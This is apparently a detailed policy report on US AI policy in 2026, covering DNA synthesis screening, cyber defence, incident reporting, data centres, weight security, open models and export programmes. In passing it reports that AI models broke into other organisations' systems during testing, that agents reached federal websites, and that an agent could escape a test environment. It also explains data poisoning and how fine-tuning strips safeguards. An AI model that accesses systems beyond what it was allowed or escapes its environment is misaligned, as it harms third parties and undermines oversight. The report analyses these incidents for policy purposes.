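Of the three, the SAFE AI Act fits the incidents of summer 2026 best. Its evaluators would already be inside a company during training and testing, when the break-ins happened. Its liability rule would cover a model's unintended actions against third parties, so a business hacked by a model could seek damages from the developer without showing that anyone intended the hack. It is also the only one that could slow the race directly, through its power to limit the growth of capabilities. Using that power would require an agreed measure of capability, and CAISI's scores still change with the choice of tests.

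Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028. By comparison, the White House's plan was less than 18 months old in December 2026.

All three proposals have little time left in their present form. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. All three proposals would create a new federal AI regulator, and in March the White House opposed creating any. The task force's recommendations, due about six weeks into the new Congress, should show whether the White House still opposes one.

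## Biosecurity, cyber defence and AI incidents

Testing a model before release can do little about misuse once the model's weights are public. Some of the plan's safety measures would still help by making an attack harder to carry out or easier to survive. They involve checking who buys synthetic DNA and improving the defences of power companies, hospitals and government agencies. The White House took more than a year to issue its DNA policy, which was released in November 2026 and is fairly strict. The cyber measures have produced less.

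### Why the plan puts a checkpoint at DNA orders

An AI model can explain biology, suggest a design or help troubleshoot a failed experiment, but someone who wants to build a pathogen from a design still has to obtain the genetic material. Many laboratories get theirs from companies that make DNA or RNA to order (together, "synthetic nucleic acids"). Such a supplier can stop a dangerous project whether the buyer's advice came from a textbook, an American chatbot or a Chinese model running on the buyer's own computer.

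Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesiser, which prints DNA on the premises. No supplier then sees the individual orders, so they go unchecked unless the machine screens them.

Screening can't cover everything, because people can alter existing DNA without making any from scratch. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes this point in the journal Science's coverage, as quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

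### What a supplier does with an order

In general terms, screening has four steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with known "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. If there is a match, the supplier considers whether it matters. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains that some matching sequences pose no known risk, and that federal rules let suppliers exempt them.
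3. The supplier checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material.
4. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

The customer check is necessary because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so the sequence alone often can't show whether an order is legitimate. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol covering both checks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. But a supplier that skips these checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery, which is the main argument for a binding rule.

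### From suppliers' promises to federal checks

Federal screening policy began in 2010 as voluntary guidance, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 AI order made screening a condition of research funding. OSTP released the resulting framework in April 2024. It required recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that attested to following the framework.

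According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a company attested by posting a statement on its website or by giving one to the customer and the agency funding the research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that relying on such statements left dangerous gaps. A company could attest honestly while unknowingly running poor software.

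On May 5, 2025, before the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He also wanted enforcement built in, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The plan's call for enforcement in July therefore repeated an instruction agencies already had to follow. Its other biosecurity request, a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers, had no such deadline.

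OSTP missed the 90-day deadline by a long way. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. In late August, the Wilson Center could find neither the enforcement mechanism nor the data-sharing mechanism. It is also unclear how firmly the old rules applied in the meantime. The Wilson Center treated them as still in force, but *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes Trump's order as countermanding the funding requirement.

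During the wait, the White House finished another policy under the same order. On July 28, 2026, it restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful, and some research abroad. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy considers an experiment's possible consequences instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens. This change is sensible if AI makes it easier to design something that isn't on any list. The policy also calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to the title of Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

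### The November 2026 policy

The replacement framework came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Its full name is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The main differences, drawn from summaries by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and by a research-training organisation in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), are these:

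| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same group |
| How a supplier qualifies | It attests to following the framework | It meets federal standards and appears on a public list |
| Who checks the screening software | No federal verification | NIST |
| Benchtop machines | Covers their sale | New machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
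| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers and screeners both report to federal authorities |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) and keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and red-team the screeners and suppliers. The Department of Health and Human Services will keep the list of approved suppliers.

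The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties now give universities a strong reason to control what their staff order.

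On paper, the new policy delivers most of the plan's first biosecurity action, though its requirements are phased in and don't take full effect until October 2027. The data-sharing action does not appear to have been carried out yet. Reports under the policy go to federal authorities such as the FBI, and NTI's summary includes no exchange of information between suppliers, so a customer refused by one supplier could still try another.

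### Who the policy leaves out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to comply. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. One that also serves universities may screen everyone, because running two systems is a nuisance. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 also quotes, hopes for this result. He welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague.

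The policy also doesn't apply to benchtop machines that laboratories already own. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

Money may be a more immediate problem. NIST has a year to write the standards, verify the screeners and test the whole system, and the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he wasn't sure the money would arrive.

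Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier selling in the United States, and it has two bipartisan bills to work from. The Senate bill, S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Tom Cotton (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), would require suppliers to screen orders and customers regardless of who is paying. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills, which would have to be reintroduced, and pass the result early in the next Congress, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year.

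The politics are unusually favourable. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rule was easier for the AI companies to support because it would apply to another industry. The DNA companies would bear the cost but signed anyway, presumably because a law would also bind their cheaper competitors.

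Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees the same convergence of industry and both parties. She warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it. She also thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers.

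### How much AI changes the danger

Researchers don't have a single good measure of how much AI adds to biological risk. The most direct evidence would come from uplift studies, but NIST's guidance on those was still a draft in November 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more fully than American models did, but this doesn't establish that a reader could act on the answers in a laboratory.

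*Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, treats general chatbots and biological design tools as separate policy problems. Chatbots mainly help people who lack knowledge. Biological design tools, which are trained on data such as protein sequences, can propose new molecules and are most useful to people who already have expertise. The plan's frontier-model tests are aimed mostly at chatbots, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI test biological design tools too.

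Protein design tools are the bigger challenge for screening, because screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) ran a computer-based test in which they used AI to redesign proteins of concern, then checked whether suppliers' screening tools recognised the corresponding genes. The tools couldn't do so reliably. Patches then greatly improved detection of the redesigned versions most likely to keep their function. Screening software can evidently be updated to detect such designs, but someone has to find the weakness first and every supplier has to install the update.

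Attackers' tools are also improving. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, think that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are patched further. They work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has championed DNA screening for years, but they say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough. Their targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to spot sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both targets, some dangerous orders could get through.

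Screening still seems worth having. It places little burden on honest customers and makes misuse harder for people with little skill and few contacts, whom a chatbot would help most. Its value against experts with good design tools will depend on how often NIST updates its tests. NTI wants Congress to make sure those tests include AI-designed sequences.

### The cyber-defence actions

The plan has eight actions on cyber defence and incident response. The White House expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, and worried about infrastructure owners with little money for security. But many of the actions are about attacks on AI systems themselves. In "data poisoning", for example, someone slips bad examples into the data a model learns from. Restoring an ordinary backup may not fix that, because the backup can contain the same bad data.

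The main actions are:

- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Banks and electricity companies already have centres of this kind. If one member notices a new sort of attack, the centre can warn the rest.
- DHS is to publish guidance for companies on fixing vulnerabilities specific to AI, and agencies are to pass on the ones they know about.
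- The Defense Department is to keep refining its guides to responsible AI, and the intelligence agencies are to publish a standard for checking that AI systems are secure and reliable.
- CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, is to add AI to its playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. Security chiefs would have to consult their agency's AI and privacy officials, and CAISI where appropriate.

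Some of this existed before the plan, including the playbooks, which CISA published in 2021, and the Defense Department's guides. In December 2025 CISA and its Australian counterpart issued new guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, for people who run industrial equipment such as pumps and power stations.

The AI-ISAC would be new, and there is little sign of it. The Wilson Center's account of the August 2026 audit describes no finished work on any of the eight actions, and mentions neither the AI-ISAC nor revised playbooks. It does report activity on classified systems. NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, told agencies to plan for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. Another memorandum, NSPM-12, dealt with cloud security, but neither does much for small water companies.

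### The June 2026 order's clearinghouse

The plan only called for agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. Trump's June 2026 order went further, with a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and measures to harden the government's own systems.

The case for a clearinghouse is that AI can find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them. If several companies use strong models to examine the same widely used program, they may send its maintainers hundreds of reports, many of them duplicates or mistakes. A central body can confirm which flaws are real, prioritise the dangerous ones and send them to people who can fix them before criminals learn of them. It would be especially useful while "trusted partners" have the early access to the most capable models that the order gives them, since those partners should find many flaws.

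Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix, and many hospitals and local governments run old software that they can't easily update. Getting fixes installed is easier on federal systems, because the president can order agencies to install them but generally can't order private companies to do so. The clearinghouse also needs very good security, because a store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for spies.

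### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

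The British findings support some of the plan's measures more than others. A company that left an old flaw unfixed would have benefited from help for poorly funded infrastructure owners and from an AI-ISAC that spread warnings quickly, but not from guidance on poisoned training data. Basic security is also the obvious protection against open models such as Kimi K3, which did well in July's tests on a weakly defended network.

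### Does a company have to report an incident?

Some of the year's incidents had no criminal behind them. Besides the break-ins during testing that AI companies disclosed over the summer, OpenAI's agents reached federal websites in September 2026. There seems to be no general federal rule that obliges an AI company to tell the government about an incident like that. The closest ones each miss it:

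- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's rule to carry it out is in force. But it is written for the victims of an attack. It doesn't ask whoever caused one to come forward.
- Securities rules make listed companies disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. OpenAI has put off selling its shares to the public, and these rules also focus on harm to the company's own systems.
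- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally. It doesn't require anyone to report a break-in, and intent is hard to establish when a model acted without instructions.
- Federal contracts can require a supplier to report breaches of government data, but not necessarily what its model did to someone else.

The remaining reporting provisions are the task force's demand for reports, which carries no penalty for ignoring it, and California's law, which requires some serious incidents to be reported to the state.

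When an AI agent visits a federal website, the agency can at least look for traces in its own records. A small business may not know that an unusual visitor was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. The developer has the logs that show what the agent was trying to do and whether it did the same thing elsewhere, so a reporting system that relies on victims will miss many incidents.

A reporting rule would have to define an incident carefully. Agents routinely visit public websites for legitimate reasons, and an agency that received a report of every visit would soon stop reading them. Unauthorised access, or an agent escaping a test environment, would be a better trigger.

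The new DNA policy uses federal money to make suppliers report flagged orders and keep records for eight years, and it didn't need a new law. The government could put similar terms in its contracts with AI developers, which already include terms on ideological bias. These terms would cover OpenAI, but not developers that don't sell to the government.

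## Data centres, power and chip factories

Every frontier developer needs data centres full of specialised chips and enough electricity to run them, whether or not it sells to the government. The White House argued in the plan that slow permits and a stagnant grid were holding both back. The Wilson Center notes that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have also called energy a bottleneck. The administration has since chosen sites, eased permitting and offered money for power lines. But by late August 2026, the Wilson Center's auditors could not identify a completed data centre or any new power capacity that resulted from the plan.

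### Faster permits

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions, such as granting a permit or leasing land. The plan's main remedy is the "categorical exclusion". An agency decides in advance that a kind of action normally has no significant effect, and projects of that kind skip the full study.

Trump turned this into an instruction on the day the plan came out. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), or Executive Order 14318, covers data centres and most of what they depend on, including power lines, gas turbines and chip plants. A project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

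- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The order also presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not bring the project under NEPA. A $10 billion data centre could therefore receive $4 billion in federal loans, and the loans alone probably wouldn't trigger a review.

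The largest sites benefit least from these exemptions. A builder who fills in streams or wetlands needs a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. According to the Compute Law Blog, a general nationwide permit now covers AI data centres, but only for small wetland fills. A bigger project needs its own permit and environmental review.

For those projects, the plan relies on FAST-41, a process named after a 2015 law. The federal Permitting Council coordinates the agencies involved and publishes a timetable for their decisions. This makes permitting more orderly, but projects still have to meet the same environmental standards.

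By August 2026, two data-centre projects had FAST-41 coverage. One is an extension to a QTS campus in Richmond, Virginia, and the other is the PORTS campus in Ohio. According to the Permitting Council, QTS expected to start construction on its extension by January 2028. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* reports that the council's director, Emily Domenech, said handling a data centre, its power plant and its transmission line in parallel saves 25% of the time per project. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet of shorter permitting times.

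### Federal land

The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites on its own land in April 2025, three months before the plan. The day after the plan's release, the Department of Energy picked four to offer to private developers. They have made uneven progress:

- Paducah, Kentucky, is the furthest along. Brookfield is to develop a campus of 1.8 gigawatts (GW), and NextEra is to build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at over $100 billion and expects construction to end in 2031.
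- At Savannah River, South Carolina, the NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease. The proposal is for a 1 GW data centre and about 2 GW of generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power. Amentum has no final lease, and the project still needs safety, security and other approvals.
- At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department invited proposals for two parcels, received some and then turned them down for now. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that it wanted to concentrate on completing and signing leases in Ohio and Kentucky.
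- At Idaho National Laboratory, it asked companies for proposals in September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, so each of these campuses would need about as much power as a city.

### The PORTS campus

In March 2026, the Energy and Commerce Departments announced the biggest project, which was separate from the four. It is a partnership at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon, Ohio, which enriched uranium during the Cold War. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, and its affiliate SB Energy planned 10 GW of data centres and 10 GW of new generation, nearly all of it from gas. According to the Department of Energy (2026), $33.3 billion for the gas plants would come from Japan under a trade agreement. The department said it was leasing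 federal land for the campus.

Most of the campus has since moved to private land beside the federal site, where SB Energy's FAST-41 application, *Portsmouth Data Center*, places the complex on about 2,700 acres. The company asked for no permitting help from the Energy Department and expected no federal financing for the data centres themselves. It wanted the Permitting Council's help only with the Army Corps permit.

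The council announced coverage in June. The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) shows that it applies to two data-centre buildings on about 1,300 acres. By late November, agencies had finished two of the four reviews. The Army Corps had requested and received more time for the other two, and the new target completion date is January 29, 2027.

OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that the first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. SB Energy's filing with the securities regulator describes 17 buildings with 8,024 MW of computing capacity, according to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026). At full capacity, the buildings would use about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as more than six million American homes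 use. *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (WKKJ, 2026) reports that only two of the 17 would be on federal land.

Salley also checked the permit records and found no proof that full-scale construction had started. In September, SB Energy had yet to open a data centre and had about 800 MW under construction, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. It had no gas plant running either, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*.

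It's hard to credit much of PORTS to the plan. The land is mostly private, a trade deal supplies the money for the gas plants, and OpenAI's demand for computing would exist anyway. The administration brought the parties together, and the FAST-41 timetable may keep the Army Corps on schedule. But even without the order, the project would probably have needed the same permit and faced the same wait for power plants.

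### The grid and who pays for it

The plan proposes four actions for the grid, in rough sequence. The first is to keep existing power plants open and find ways to use backup generators when demand peaks. The second is to get more out of existing power lines and have large users cut their consumption at critical moments. The third is to connect new sources that can run on demand, such as gas, geothermal and nuclear plants, and change market rules to reward reliability. The fourth is a strategy that ties the other three together.

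According to the Wilson Center's audit, agencies have taken two substantial steps. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion through a programme called SPARK, partly to replace old wires with ones that carry more power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity sales between states, ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. The audit found no evidence that either step had yet produced new transmission capacity or shorter waits for a connection.

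Many Americans worry that they will pay for data centres through their electricity bills. The administration has responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Under the Energy Department's application of the pledge to PORTS, the developer supplies or buys new power, pays for the power lines and for capacity even if it doesn't use it, creates local jobs and helps the grid in emergencies. SB Energy has promised $4.2 billion for transmission in southern Ohio.

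The pledge addresses the most obvious cost, building lines and power plants for a single customer, but deals less well with timing. The first 800 MW at PORTS will come mainly from the existing grid, so the campus will add to demand before most of its own plants add to supply, which could raise prices for everyone. State regulators may also have the final say. For instance, the power agreement at Paducah still needs approval from Kentucky's utility commission.

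The Trump administration turned to federal land partly to avoid local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). This has only partly worked. The two counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoria on data centres, although these don't apply inside the city. In Pike County, Ohio, about 100 people filled a public meeting on November 24, many with complaints. County commissioners are negotiating for payments of $3 billion to $4 billion over the life of the deal if SB Energy builds all 17 data centres, but the terms are not yet binding.

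### Chip factories

The plan has only two actions on making chips in America. The Commerce Department is to keep running the subsidy programme from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but with a stronger return for taxpayers and without "extraneous policy requirements". The White House didn't list these requirements, though Biden's Commerce Department had, for example, asked applicants seeking large grants to plan childcare for their workers. Commerce is also to make sure that its semiconductor grants and research speed up the use of AI in chipmaking.

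According to the Wilson Center, the result is a revised call for research proposals that now includes AI-assisted chip design and automated manufacturing. Factories take years to build, so this is unlikely to affect the supply of AI chips soon. In the longer run, domestic factories would protect American developers if a blockade or war cut off foreign suppliers. This protection matters more to the race with China than to the safety of any model.

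### What more computing means for safety

The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls the project a "frontier training" data centre, meaning it will be used to make new frontier models as well as run existing ones. If power is the bottleneck, relieving it will bring more capable models sooner and leave less time to learn how to control them. This effect lies mostly in the future, since the first part of PORTS won't open until 2028. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 came from data centres that companies had built without the plan's help. Neither the plan nor the order makes permission to build depend on how a developer tests its models.

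The best safety argument for the building programme is that it keeps more data centres in the United States, where courts and inspectors can reach them and Congress can pass laws that bind them. If developers can't get power at home, some will build abroad, where another government decides who may enter the building. A campus with several gigawatts of gas plants is also very hard to hide, which would help anyone enforcing a limit on training.

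The government has so far made little use of this advantage. Biden's rule that owners report large computing clusters has lapsed. When the government is the landlord, it could write safety conditions into the lease, such as requiring tenants to let CAISI test the models they train there. Trump's order sets no such condition. At PORTS, such a condition would cover only two buildings unless OpenAI agreed to apply it to the whole campus.

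### Protecting model weights from theft

Most safeguards on a closed model, such as filtering requests and cutting off customers who misuse it, work only while its developer controls the weights. A thief could run the model without those safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model, but the stolen model might be one that its developer had judged too dangerous to release. A rival government that stole the weights would also immediately gain whatever lead the model represented.

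One section of the plan covers high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. Defence and intelligence agencies are to work with NIST on technical standards strict enough for these centres to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Agencies are also to adopt more computing systems approved for classified work, and the NNSA has since opened its first cloud service for secret nuclear data. But companies train frontier models in commercial data centres. For companies, the plan includes only a general action, under which agencies are to work with leading developers to protect against hackers, insiders and other threats.

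The first product is a NIST draft, SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. NIST published it in July and took comments until September 25. It begins from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and looks for what is different about AI. Among the threats it describes are:

- insiders who copy a model, a category in which Guo and Tomlinson include AI agents, because agents act on their own inside the system;
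- attacks on firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine, which can survive even if the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls everything;
- customers who share a chip and find traces of the previous customer's data in its memory;
- suppliers, or spies among them, who plant a back door in hardware before it arrives;
- "distillation", in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers.

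The draft's main recommendation is "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program each time they request access, even if already inside the network. A thief with one stolen password could then reach much less. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip works on it, so that even the data centre's operators can't read it. Other measures include chips that verify a machine's software before it starts, detailed logs of who accessed which model, and human approval before a model goes into use.

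Together these would make theft considerably harder for criminals and for a single dishonest employee. They would be less reliable against a foreign intelligence service, which might bribe a technician, tamper with a shipment or get into the building. Guo and Tomlinson list supply-chain attacks as a threat, but leave protecting the building, its power and cooling, its staff and its supply chain to a separate effort. The plan covers part of this with an action to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of data centres and the power and telecommunications networks they rely on.

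The draft also has little legal force. Private companies can ignore it. NIST guidance doesn't apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, so the draft doesn't automatically cover the data centres named in the plan's heading. It contains basic recommendations rather than requirements that an inspector could check one by one. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork and acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own.

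Guo and Tomlinson advise building security in from the start, because adding it later costs more. But SB Energy is already seeking permits for specific buildings at PORTS, and OpenAI expects to use the first of them in 2028. If NIST takes another year or two to finish its standards, the largest campus in the country could be partly built before anyone has settled how well it should be protected.

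## Open models, AI exports and chip controls

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them without stealing them. The White House wanted America to have leading open models of this kind and friendly countries to buy American chips, models and software. It also wanted to deny computing power to "foreign adversaries", chiefly China.

The plan's aims of exporting American AI and restricting rivals' access to it conflict because exports can reach countries they weren't meant for. Anyone in the world can download open weights, and a chip sold to a company in Malaysia may end up in China. The administration has also let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, which is harder to reconcile with the plan.

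### Why the White House wants open models

The White House gave four reasons for encouraging open-weight models. Startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier. Businesses and governments can run them on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a vendor. Academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. And if companies and universities around the world build on American open models, those models could become global standards, which would give the United States influence abroad. The Wilson Center reports that Kratsios made a similar case to Asian and Pacific ministers in 2025, linking open models to sovereignty, privacy and customisation.

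The plan would support open models indirectly, through five actions that don't involve paying anyone to build one or asking a company to release one. Three would make computing power easier to get, through the National AI Research Resource and a financial market in computing time. A startup could buy a month of computing at today's price in a spot market, or use a forward market to fix a price now for computing it needs next year. The other two are the research strategy and meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

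Private companies have started work related to the missing market. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions reached preliminary agreements to create platforms that treat AI computing as an asset for investors, according to the Wilson Center. This might make data centres cheaper to finance, but the agreements don't by themselves let a university buy a week of computing time.

### Can anyone make an open model safe?

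The main safety objection to open weights is that once people have copies, neither the developer nor a government can take them back. In June 2026, the US government could temporarily restrict foreigners' access to an Anthropic model because Anthropic still controlled it.

People can also remove the safeguards. They can run the model without filters, or weaken its refusals by briefly training it further on examples of compliance. This further training takes far less computing than the original training, so even a careful developer can't rely on the model's safety training surviving.

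Supporters of open models reply that researchers can study how these models work and test them without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with the Chinese models. A hospital can also use one to look for flaws in its software without sending the code to anyone. These are real benefits, especially for research into interpretability and control. But researchers can get many of them from models well short of the frontier, while the danger comes mostly from the strongest models.

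Supporters also argue that if American companies stopped publishing weights, people would use Chinese models instead. This argument is stronger when Chinese open models are ahead of American ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. So an attacker gained little from Ergo's release, at least in general ability, because a stronger Chinese model was available for free.

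The argument would fail if an American company published a model that was ahead of every Chinese one or unusually good at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens. It also addresses misuse better than influence, because American open models that are too weak to add to the danger can also be too weak to become the global standard the White House hoped for.

Estimates of the gap vary with the test. In the summer, CAISI put it at about six months overall and four months in hacking. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Raschka's estimate of three months may be too short, because it uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and some Chinese models have done better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. A range of three to seven months seems fair.

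### Anthropic against the Open Secure AI Alliance

American AI companies disagree about open weights. The Wilson Center describes Anthropic as an ardent opponent and says the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly called open models inherently unsafe. Nvidia and other American companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in response.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when thousands of companies run their own instead of renting from a few large developers.

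Amodei's view is strongest for models that can do serious harm if someone removes their safeguards, because the developer's control is the main protection against that harm. It is weaker for a small model that translates documents. A government could reasonably test models before release and object only if a model's weights would give the public a dangerous ability that no open model already provides. The plan leaves the release decision to the developer. The voluntary review under the June 2026 order could still help, because it comes before release, when the outcome can still be changed.

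### Selling the full stack

The White House wanted to export the "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and warned that countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. On October 21, 2025, the Commerce Department launched the export programme that Trump had called for in Executive Order 14320, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. A full-stack package includes chips and servers, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, applications, and services such as cloud computing.

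The process has four steps:

1. Companies form a consortium and propose a package. They must name at least one target country or region, identify the foreign competition there and explain how the package would serve American interests.
2. The department checks the proposal against the programme's rules and aims, its national security risks and its cybersecurity. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* explains that proposals are stronger where American help could tip a buyer's choice away from a supplier in a "country of concern".
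3. The Commerce Secretary consults other agencies and decides which packages to support.
4. American officials offer those packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The consortia can get diplomatic help, access to federal financing and faster reviews of their export licences.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications to the US AI export program. That was three times what officials had expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*), and they also worried about having too few staff to do the work.

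On November 16, 2026, the department chose 33 consortia. Only 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, because some lead several (Prokerala, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud service and combines its AI models with those of other companies (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack.

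A chosen consortium gets government support but no customer, so the programme's effect on foreign buyers is still unknown. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The list gives some reason to worry about this, because Microsoft and IBM have sold abroad for decades and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would achieve more if officials concentrated on buyers seriously considering a Chinese supplier.

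Some of the largest exports come from agreements between governments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department made a deal with Qatar that allows the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

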